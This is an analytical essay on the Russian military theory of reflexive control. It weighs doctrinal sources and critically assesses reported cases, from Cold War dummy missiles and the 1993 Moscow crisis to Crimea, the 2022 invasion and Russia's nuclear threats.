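Jaitner and Kantola, in *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations*, call the theory of reflexive control "deeply rooted within Russian Information Warfare concepts". The articles by Turko, Komov and Chausov support this if "concepts" means ideas that officers discuss in journals. Evidence that the theory is part of military doctrine, a state's officially adopted views on war, has to come from official documents.

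The Russian Defence Ministry's 2011 *Conceptual Views Regarding the Activities of the Armed Forces* defines information war as a confrontation between states that includes damaging information systems, undermining political and economic systems, "massive brainwashing of the population", and "forcing the state to make decisions in the interests of the confronting party". Thomas regards the last phrase as a "somewhat hidden" definition of reflexive control, no different from Tarakanov's 1974 formula.

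Tarakanov describes an enemy who receives reasons and infers a decision from them, while the ministry mentions neither reasons nor inference. If a state disabled another country's banks until that country's government signed a treaty, it would be forcing a decision in its own interest, but the government would know that it was acting under duress.

The term "reflexive control" does not appear in the ministry's definitions, its principles or its rules for preventing and resolving conflicts. The ministry introduces information war mainly as a threat that other countries pose to Russia, but it lists operational deception, intelligence and electronic warfare among the armed forces' own activities. Deception therefore has official standing without Lefebvre's theory. The Cyber Policy Portal reproduces another official list of Russia's defence tasks in information security, which includes "information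 confrontation" and countering psychological influence but does not name reflexive control. The ministry may have deliberately kept the theory out of a public paper, but the paper would still not be evidence that the ministry had adopted it.

N. N. Tyutyunnikov's 2018 book *Military Thought in Terms and Definitions* does define reflexive control, and also has entries on reflexive analysis and information packets. Thomas reports that the journal *Military Thought* published it in three volumes. The entries on reflexion are dated from 2011 to 2014 and define reflexive control in several ways. In one, the controlling side sends the enemy a "justification" for a decision, as in Lefebvre. In another, it forces him into irrational decisions, which a target reasoning correctly from false grounds would not make. The entry on information packets nearly repeats a passage in Kazakov and Kiryushin's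 article. Tyutyunnikov probably collected definitions from individual officers' writings, as the book doesn't read like an official glossary. If so, it shows that military authors used the term, but not that the General Staff had settled what it meant.

Major General A. F. Klimenko wrote in *Military Thought* in 1997 that a state's published military doctrine has both a normative and a reflexive function. The normative function is presumably to tell the state's own forces how to prepare and fight. The reflexive function is to influence the competing side, which reads the same text. Ionov had suggested publishing a distorted doctrine, but on Klimenko's account a truthful one could work as well. For example, if a government announces that it will answer an attack on its satellites with missile strikes, and means it, a rival may reasonably decide to leave the satellites alone.

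Thomas remarks that very few American analysts have considered the publication of Russian military doctrine to be a reflexive control operation. It might be useful for them to read it that way. But any country that announces what it would fight for is trying to influence foreign decisions, and NATO does the same when it promises to defend every member. Klimenko's argument concerns the doctrine's effect on foreign readers, and it doesn't imply that the doctrine instructs Russian commanders to use reflexive control.

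### Orlyansky's doubts

Some Russian military authors thought their colleagues expected too much of information. V. I. Orlyansky argued this in two articles that Yüksel discusses. In 2007 he objected to classifying measures that influence the human mind as information warfare. He thought they were closer to psychological operations, in which deception has only limited uses, such as exaggerating a danger to disorganise enemy troops.

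In 2008 he accepted that information can have some influence on individuals and populations but wrote that specialists rated its effectiveness as "rather low". He thought research on shaping people's consciousness might prove promising in the long run, but that it was too early to insist that working methods existed. He also denied that information could replace weapons, arguing that it had no effect without a carrier, such as a weapon system.

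Orlyansky's doubts count most heavily against the broadest claims. If it is hard to change what a population believes about its government, Komov's methods of suggestion and pressure are much less useful. The doubts count for less against battlefield deception, which doesn't require changing anyone's values or loyalties. A general who moves his reserve because of a false report about enemy tanks has only changed his mind about where the tanks are, and people change beliefs of that kind easily and often.

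It is also uncertain how far Orlyansky was writing about Lefebvre's theory. In the 2007 passage that Yüksel quotes, Orlyansky's sentence begins with "They", and Yüksel has added "RC" in brackets. The 2008 quotations concern information and influence in general and would apply equally to leaflets and radio broadcasts, though Orlyansky may have had reflexive control in mind.

### Yüksel's study of *Military Thought*

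Yüksel places Orlyansky among the "traditionalists", officers who put armed force at the centre of war, rather than the "modernists", who gave more weight to information and technology. Both labels are Yüksel's. The modernists brought reflexive control into the discussion of information warfare, while the traditionalists doubted that it worked and wanted to confine it to psychological operations. The traditionalists were mostly senior in rank and generally prevailed in the high command. Yüksel concludes that the high command never agreed on what reflexive control meant or was for, and calls the concept "essentially contested".

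The evidence for this conclusion is thinner than the figure of 43 articles suggests. Yüksel chose articles that discussed or used any of five concepts: reflexive control, forecasting, the correlation of forms and methods, the initial period of war, and combat readiness. The pages on reflexive control cite only about half a dozen articles from the journal, and Orlyansky is the only sceptic among their authors. Yüksel names General Makhmut Gareyev, the president of the Academy of Military Science, and Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov as leading traditionalists but doesn't quote either on reflexive control. Their seniority is therefore weak evidence of what the high command thought of it.

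"Essentially contested" is also slightly too strong. Philosophers use the phrase for concepts such as democracy, where people can agree on all the facts and still dispute what the word covers. Some of the Russian disagreement was like this, such as the dispute over whether psychological influence is part of information warfare. But Orlyansky also asked whether the methods work, and trials or combat records could help answer that question. The articles Yüksel discusses are mostly arguments about concepts and contain little such evidence.

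Officers kept using the term after 2010, when the study ends, despite Orlyansky's criticism. In 2012 S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov described strategic deterrence in *Military Thought* as a "reflexive game" over how each side pictures victory, defeat and unacceptable damage. V. L. Makhnin discussed reflexive processes at length in the same journal a year later.

The idea was still in use after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Information Battleship in Military Social Administration*, Veremchuk, Krutilin and Yeranosyan (2023) describe methods of "reflexive management", probably another translation of *refleksivnoe upravlenie*, and their use by Russia's information operations troops. Veremchuk and Krutilin work at the Defence Ministry's Military University, so their statement that troops use these methods carries more weight than a theorist's recommendation. But they published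 it in the sociology section of a political journal, in an article that also covers managing information among Russia's own servicemen. They cite no order, manual or operation, and the only work on reflexive control in their bibliography is a 2013 article by G. L. Smolyan in the proceedings of the Systems Analysis Institute, where Tsygichko and Chereshkin had worked.

Officers writing about the war in Ukraine have had more pressing subjects than reflexive control. CEPA, an American research institute, surveyed Russian military thinkers after the Kremlin revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. It found that their writing on ground warfare covered small units, drones, precise artillery and the difficulty of fighting in cities. Its account of that writing mentions camouflage as a way to protect a single howitzer from drones, but does not mention reflexive control.

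## Reported uses and the dispute over what they prove

Russian officers' articles and official papers describe few actual operations, so the claim that Russia practises reflexive control depends mostly on incidents that analysts have labelled reflexive control. An incident is an example only if there is evidence that one side wanted the target to make a particular decision and gave it grounds to do so, and that the target made the decision because of those grounds. Evidence of the plan would show an attempt even if the target did something else, but a successful case wouldn't show that the planners had read Lefebvre.

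### Missiles, a missile shield and a radio

In his 2004 survey, Thomas describes how the Soviet authorities drove fake intercontinental missiles through Cold War parades. The dummies had huge noses, which suggested that each missile carried several warheads. The organisers knew that foreign attachés would attend, since parades were one of the few legal ways to gather military information, and would report what they saw in detail. The authorities also planted other disinformation so that Western intelligence services checking on the missiles would find apparent proof of them. According to Thomas, the aim was to make foreign scientists waste time and money copying a technology that led nowhere.

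This plan fits the theory well because it was meant to influence a decision and set out how false information would reach the people making it. But Thomas names no scientist or laboratory that was deceived, and his only source is a 1999 article in a Moscow newspaper. He also says the Soviet Union wanted the West to overrate Soviet missiles. A Western government that did so might have built more missiles of its own, which Moscow is unlikely to have wanted.

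Some Russians believe the United States did something similar to them with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. They think it drew the Soviet Union into an arms race that exhausted its economy. Thomas reports this view but cites no American document that states such an aim, and no figures for what the Soviet Union spent in response. The United States may simply have wanted a missile shield. Some Russians then wondered whether the idea of information warfare was another American trap, meant to make Russia spend heavily on technology beyond its reach.

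Thomas's most detailed case comes from Moscow in October 1993, when members of parliament opposed to President Yeltsin were occupying the White House, the parliament building. As he tells it, the police let demonstrators overrun one of their communications posts, presumably to give the crowd a working radio. Two senior Interior Ministry officers then used an otherwise silent frequency to stage a conversation about storming the building. One of them kept saying that the troops must get "the Chechen" and kill him if they had to. The speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, was a Chechen. Within minutes, he and the former vice president, Alexander Rutskoi, came out on the balcony and told the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them.

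If this is true, it meets the test. But Thomas heard it in 1994 from a single Interior Ministry lieutenant, and the story conveniently turns the loss of a police post into part of a clever plan. The leaders' supposed reasoning is also odd, because if they expected troops to storm the building, they had good reason to keep thousands of supporters around it rather than send them across the city. Khasbulatov and Rutskoi had just seen the police give way to a crowd, so they may have thought they were winning. Thomas also says the plan was to get the parliamentarians out of the building, but the speech from the balcony sent away only their supporters.

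### The Sarajevo market

On 28 August 1995, while Bosnian Serb forces were besieging Sarajevo, a mortar shell exploded by the city's Markale market. It killed 43 people, according to the charges against the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić. Colonel Andrei Demurenko, the Russian chief of staff of the UN's Sarajevo sector, believed that somebody had disguised the attack to confuse decision-makers, and he called it an excellent example of reflexive control. Thomas quotes him as saying that he did not deny Serb guilt but did deny that the attack had happened as first reported. Thomas adds that an American and a Canadian officer soon supported him.

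Demurenko later went further when he testified for Dragomir Milošević, who had commanded the Serb corps around the city. IWPR's *Milosevic Defence Tries to Raise Doubts About Sarajevo Massacre* reports that Demurenko told the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal "the Serbs could not have done it", though he admitted that his inquiry had not established who fired the shell. He had left his report in Russia.

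Prosecutors at Mladić's trial argued that Demurenko had mistaken the direction of fire because the French investigators used different units of measurement, according to Detektor (2016), a Bosnian outlet that covers war crimes cases. They also said there were twelve possible firing positions and he had visited only six. Demurenko said the difference in units was unimportant because he had followed the line the French drew on a map. When the judges asked whether he had seen any Bosnian Army mortar positions along that line, he said no.

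The tribunal held Milošević's corps responsible for the shell. In 2009 the appeal judges cleared Milošević himself of planning and ordering the attack because he had been in Belgrade for medical treatment while his deputy gave the orders (Detektor 2009). On these findings, the first reports were right to blame Serb forces, and nobody was acting on staged evidence. By calling the shelling reflexive control, Demurenko went from defending the Serbs to accusing someone else, without having to name them.

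### Phishing and the "friendly embrace"

Thomas's 2019 study cites a case from *The Red Web*, a book by the Russian journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan. In 2012, supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny received emails offering instructions for a rally against Putin. Opening the attached document installed a program that overwrote their files and eventually crashed their computers. Thomas reasons that the recipients thought they were opening the document for themselves but were doing so for the Russian authorities, and he concludes that government phishing is a type of reflexive control.

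The emails meet the test if anyone opened the attachment, but so does every successful phishing email, including those criminals send to get bank passwords. Thomas also gives no evidence that the authorities sent them. Even if they did, the case is weak evidence about the armed forces, and no one needs Lefebvre's theory to work out that people who want to join a rally will open instructions for it.

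Thomas also uses an article by V. L. Makhnin to explain the war in Ukraine. Makhnin wrote that moving from cooperation to conflict can break the will of an adversary's political and military leaders, which he called strangling the enemy in a "friendly" embrace. This reminds Thomas of the truce talks Putin held with the Ukrainian president, Petro Poroshenko, immediately before a Russian invasion. He asks whether Poroshenko was the victim of such an embrace.

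Thomas cannot be right that Makhnin was discussing the conflict in Ukraine, because Makhnin's article appeared in the first issue of *Military Thought* for 2013, about a year before Russia seized Crimea and before Poroshenko was president. Thomas made the link to Ukraine himself. Makhnin could still have influenced the planners, but showing this would take some sign that they had read him and evidence of what Poroshenko did because he trusted the talks.

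The same applies to two other ideas that Thomas takes from the article. Makhnin recommended using analogies to influence reasoning, and Thomas connects this with Russian claims that the protesters on Kyiv's Maidan were Nazis. Those claims were meant to win support among Russians, and Thomas doesn't say what decision they were supposed to make. Makhnin also thought a slowly changing situation suited one form of reflexive influence. Thomas sees this in the slow pace of the fighting in Ukraine, but wars slow down for many reasons, such as exhaustion and ammunition shortages.

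### Crimea

Russia took Crimea in early 2014 with soldiers in unmarked uniforms and almost no bloodshed, and many Western analysts gave reflexive control part of the credit. The NATO Defense College study describes a "disguised blitzkrieg" that combined the theory with the Soviet doctrine of deep operations. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* makes the larger claim that Moscow used reflexive control to persuade the United States and its European allies to stay largely passive.

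Russia presumably wanted Ukrainian commanders not to fight and Western governments not to intervene. It also gave them grounds for hesitation by denying that the soldiers were its own. But it is much harder to show that anyone held back because of the denials. Ukraine's president had just fled, and the new government had hardly taken office. Euromaidan Press' *A guide to Russian propaganda. Part 5*, which treats Crimea as a case of reflexive control, concedes that Russia already had a considerable military presence there. Ukraine was not a NATO member, and probably no Western government would have fought Russia for Crimea even if the soldiers had worn Russian badges. Inaction is especially weak evidence of control, because a government that was never going to act looks the same as one that was persuaded not to.

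Other researchers reject the label "reflexive control" for Crimea altogether. In *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, Saíz Lasheras (2025) cites several of them and particularly recommends a 2019 article by Konyshev and Parfenov.

### The invasion of 2022

Jelmar de Kievit, a Dutch marine officer, made the most systematic attempt to find reflexive control in the full-scale invasion, in a 2023 article for the journal *Militaire Spectator*. He concludes that Russia used the theory to plan and carry out its campaigns in 2014 and 2022, very successfully in the first and mostly without success in the second. He started with Komov's list of eleven "intellectual" methods and added a twelfth, "disruption", based on Leonenko's remarks about technical equipment. He matched Russian actions to the list and found nine of the twelve methods.

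Some of the clearest Russian successes came from disruption, such as the cyberattack that cut Ukrainian military communications through the Viasat satellite network in the opening minutes of the invasion. But the attack, like the jamming on Chausov's 2017 list, gave commanders no grounds for a decision. Much of the disruption that de Kievit credits to reflexive control is electronic warfare.

De Kievit's best example is where Ukraine put its troops before the 2022 invasion. He thinks Russia wanted Ukrainian commanders to expect a limited attack in the south-east. In 2021 Russia twice massed forces near the border and called it an exercise. It announced that the troops were going home but left their heavy equipment behind. Early in 2022 it sent loaded landing ships from the Baltic to the Black Sea through waters that NATO watched closely, although moving the troops overland to Crimea would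 have been more discreet. When Russia invaded, Ukraine's best units were near the Donbas, the eastern region where the two sides had been fighting since 2014, and Russian troops around Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one.

This was an impressive success only if the exercises and ships caused the deployment, and Ukraine had already had reason for eight years to keep its best troops in the Donbas. Showing that they caused it would require evidence that the Ukrainian staff considered moving units to Kyiv and decided against it because of what Russia had shown them. De Kievit doesn't cite any record of such a decision. The ships may also have been there simply because the Russian navy might need to land troops on the Black Sea coast.

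There is better evidence of attempts that failed. Putin publicly appealed to the Ukrainian army to turn on its government, Russian generals contacted their Ukrainian counterparts, and automated accounts sent text messages to junior officers. Russia clearly wanted the officers to mutiny or stand aside, but they did neither. But these were open appeals from a known enemy. A faked video in which President Zelensky seemed to surrender came closer to Lefebvre's idea, since a soldier who believed it would have had a sound reason to lay down his arms. The fake was poor, and Zelensky released a real video almost at once.

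Journalists also found a riot policeman's vest in Bucha, near Kyiv. De Kievit infers that the planners trusted reflexive control to prevent serious resistance, because they had sent police to control crowds in a city that the army had not yet taken. The vest suggests that they expected an easy victory, but they may have expected it because they believed their own propaganda about how Ukrainians felt towards Russia. In that case, they had failed to meet the theory's first requirement, an accurate picture of how the opponent thinks.

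Komov's list is broad enough to cover almost anything a state does before a war. Calling the build-up an exercise was meant to calm Ukrainians, and de Kievit classifies it as pacification. A message on hacked government websites told them to "be afraid" and expect the worst, and he classifies it as deterrence. The two actions had opposite aims, yet both count as evidence for the theory. He treats the destruction of Mariupol as a way to make Ukraine yield other cities, and suggests that Ukraine's later withdrawal from Sievierodonetsk may show that it worked. But Russian forces had almost surrounded Sievierodonetsk by then, which was reason enough for Ukraine to withdraw.

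De Kievit also cites speeches by two senior officers. The chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that non-military measures should outnumber military ones by four to one, and Colonel General Andrey Kartapolov showed slides on dividing, deceiving and exhausting an enemy. De Kievit sees hints of reflexive control in the speeches. He concludes from them and from past operations that Russia still relies on the theory to plan and carry out operations. But the speeches show only that senior officers valued deception and pressure, which few people doubt.

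### Nuclear threats and Western caution

As the war went on, commentators applied the idea of reflexive control to Western decisions about weapons. Euromaidan Press has argued that Russian "nuclear mind games" ended Ukraine's plan for victory by making Western governments fear threats that Russia never carried out. In October 2025, after Donald Trump called off a meeting with Putin, the outlet reported that experts believed a reflexive control campaign had already delayed deliveries of American Tomahawk missiles to Ukraine.

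Russia wanted less Western help for Ukraine, and its threats gave Western leaders a reason for caution. But these leaders knew that Russia was trying to frighten them, so the threats lack the hidden influence that Lefebvre thought essential. They are closer to what Ionov called power pressure, and to the deterrence that every nuclear state practises. It is also unclear whether the threats were empty. If Western governments held back and Russia did not escalate, Russia may have been bluffing, or the restraint may have prevented an escalation. Later deliveries of tanks, fighters and longer-range missiles are some evidence of a bluff, although governments sent them slowly and with conditions. The Tomahawk decision could also have had other causes, such as American reluctance to part with scarce missiles.

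Intentions are just as difficult to infer from suspected sabotage. Wadenstrom, in an essay on Russian self-deception, considers a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig Airport. Whoever sent it may have wanted to blow up supplies for Ukraine, or may have wanted the Germans to find it, worry about their own security and do less for Ukraine. The drone would look the same in both cases, but only the second plan resembles reflexive control, and Wadenstrom grants that it is "exceedingly difficult to establish".

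Some writers have responded to such difficulties by relaxing the definition. Reflexive control normally requires the controlling side to understand its target. *Reflexive Control and Cognitive Vulnerability in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* argues that Russia also used it on the American public without a deep understanding of them. If the controlling side need not aim for a specific decision or understand its target, little separates reflexive control from propaganda.

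### Russian concepts and Western suspicions

Thomas would probably reply that demanding proof overlooks the danger. In his 2019 study, he objects to explaining Russian actions through Western ideas such as hybrid or grey-zone operations, and urges analysts to use Russian officers' own concepts and vocabulary. He does not think Russia uses reflexive control everywhere, but he says analysts should always consider it, and warns that ignoring it "invites being controlled by the Russians".

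He is right that borrowed terms mislead. Western writers generally use "hybrid warfare" for mixtures of regular and irregular fighting, whereas Russian writers use *gibridnaya voyna*, a literal translation, for attempts to undermine a state's legitimacy and stability from within. It also makes sense for an intelligence officer to ask whether each enemy movement is a trick, since the time this takes is small compared with the losses it may prevent. The habit is riskier for someone trying to establish what happened, because anyone who looks at every Russian action with reflexive control in mind will find a possible example in most of them, as Thomas did with the truce talks. Russian officers also have many other concepts, and an analyst can't determine which of them guided a given operation just by reading Russia on its own terms.

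Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer (2018) were much more cautious in *Russian reflexive control*, a study for Canada's defence research agency. In conclusions that Saíz Lasheras quotes at length, they found that many activities look like reflexive control but are not, and that observers easily mistake separate actions for parts of one coordinated effort. They thought it was easy to overrate the success of such campaigns and so give Russian operations more credibility than they deserve. They described reflexive control as complex, slow, fragile and fairly easy to counter once the target knows about it. For these reasons, they advised the Canadian forces against most uses of it.

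Their findings do not rule out that Russia sometimes tries reflexive control, and one of their research questions was where it had worked. But an operation that needs many coordinated efforts over a long time should be rare, so an analyst needs stronger evidence to allege one than to allege an ordinary lie.

An omission in the Russian literature has caused a sharper disagreement. In *Perceptions of hybrid war in Russia* (2020), the Finnish researchers Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela noticed that Russian authors writing about hybrid war do not refer to Lefebvre's theory. They found this strange because they considered Thomas's definition of reflexive control identical to the ideas in that debate. They suggested a plausible explanation, which they admitted was difficult to prove, that the debate was itself a strategic deception. Russian authors would leave out a Russian theory if they wanted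 hybrid war to look like a foreign invention aimed at Russia.

They also gave evidence against it. The American analyst Raymond Garthoff had compared secret and public versions of Soviet military journals in the 1950s and found the public ones remarkably accurate on doctrine. He argued that the Soviet Union could not risk misleading its own officers just to mislead Americans. Pynnöniemi and Jokela answer that the journals may now contain both accurate articles on doctrine and opinion pieces meant to steer debate, and they place most writing on hybrid war among the opinion pieces.

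Saíz Lasheras has a simpler explanation, which is that Russians discuss reflexive control in the same contexts as game theory and control systems, as a way of modelling limited decisions. He argues that serious authors would not propose using it on a whole society, because tiny differences at the start would produce wildly different results. His article is partisan on Ukraine. It calls the fall of Ukraine's government in 2014 a coup and lists other popular uprisings as successful coups, which is a reason for caution about his judgement on Crimea. This partisanship does not affect his argument about the journals, since Pynnöniemi and Jokela agree with him that the theory is missing from the debate.

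His explanation is not complete either. Turko had linked reflexive control to information warfare in 1996, and Pynnöniemi and Jokela cite a 2019 article on indirect hostile actions co-written by a Nikolai Turko, probably the same man. At least one contributor to the wider discussion therefore seems to have known the theory and thought it relevant to more than limited decisions. Still, writers on hybrid war might have left it out for ordinary reasons. Aleksandr Bartosh wrote many of the articles in the Finnish sample, so much of the omission comes from one writer. The ideas are also less alike than Pynnöniemi and Jokela suggest, because weakening a society's values and institutions is different from leading a commander to one chosen decision.

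The deeper trouble with treating silence as a sign of deception is that nothing in the public journals could then count against it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Russian staffs use reflexive control, and an even chance that writers on hybrid war will mention it. If a mention would raise his estimate to 70 per cent, silence must lower it to 30, because the two results have to average out at his starting figure:

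0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50.

He can't let both discussion of the theory and silence about it raise his estimate. Silence would be reasonable grounds for suspicion if he had separate evidence that the authors were under orders to avoid the subject. Without that evidence, silence is at least as likely from authors who have no use for the theory. Garthoff's method would be a fairer test. If restricted Russian journals discussed reflexive control as part of hybrid war while the public ones left it out, Pynnöniemi and Jokela's suspicion would have real support.
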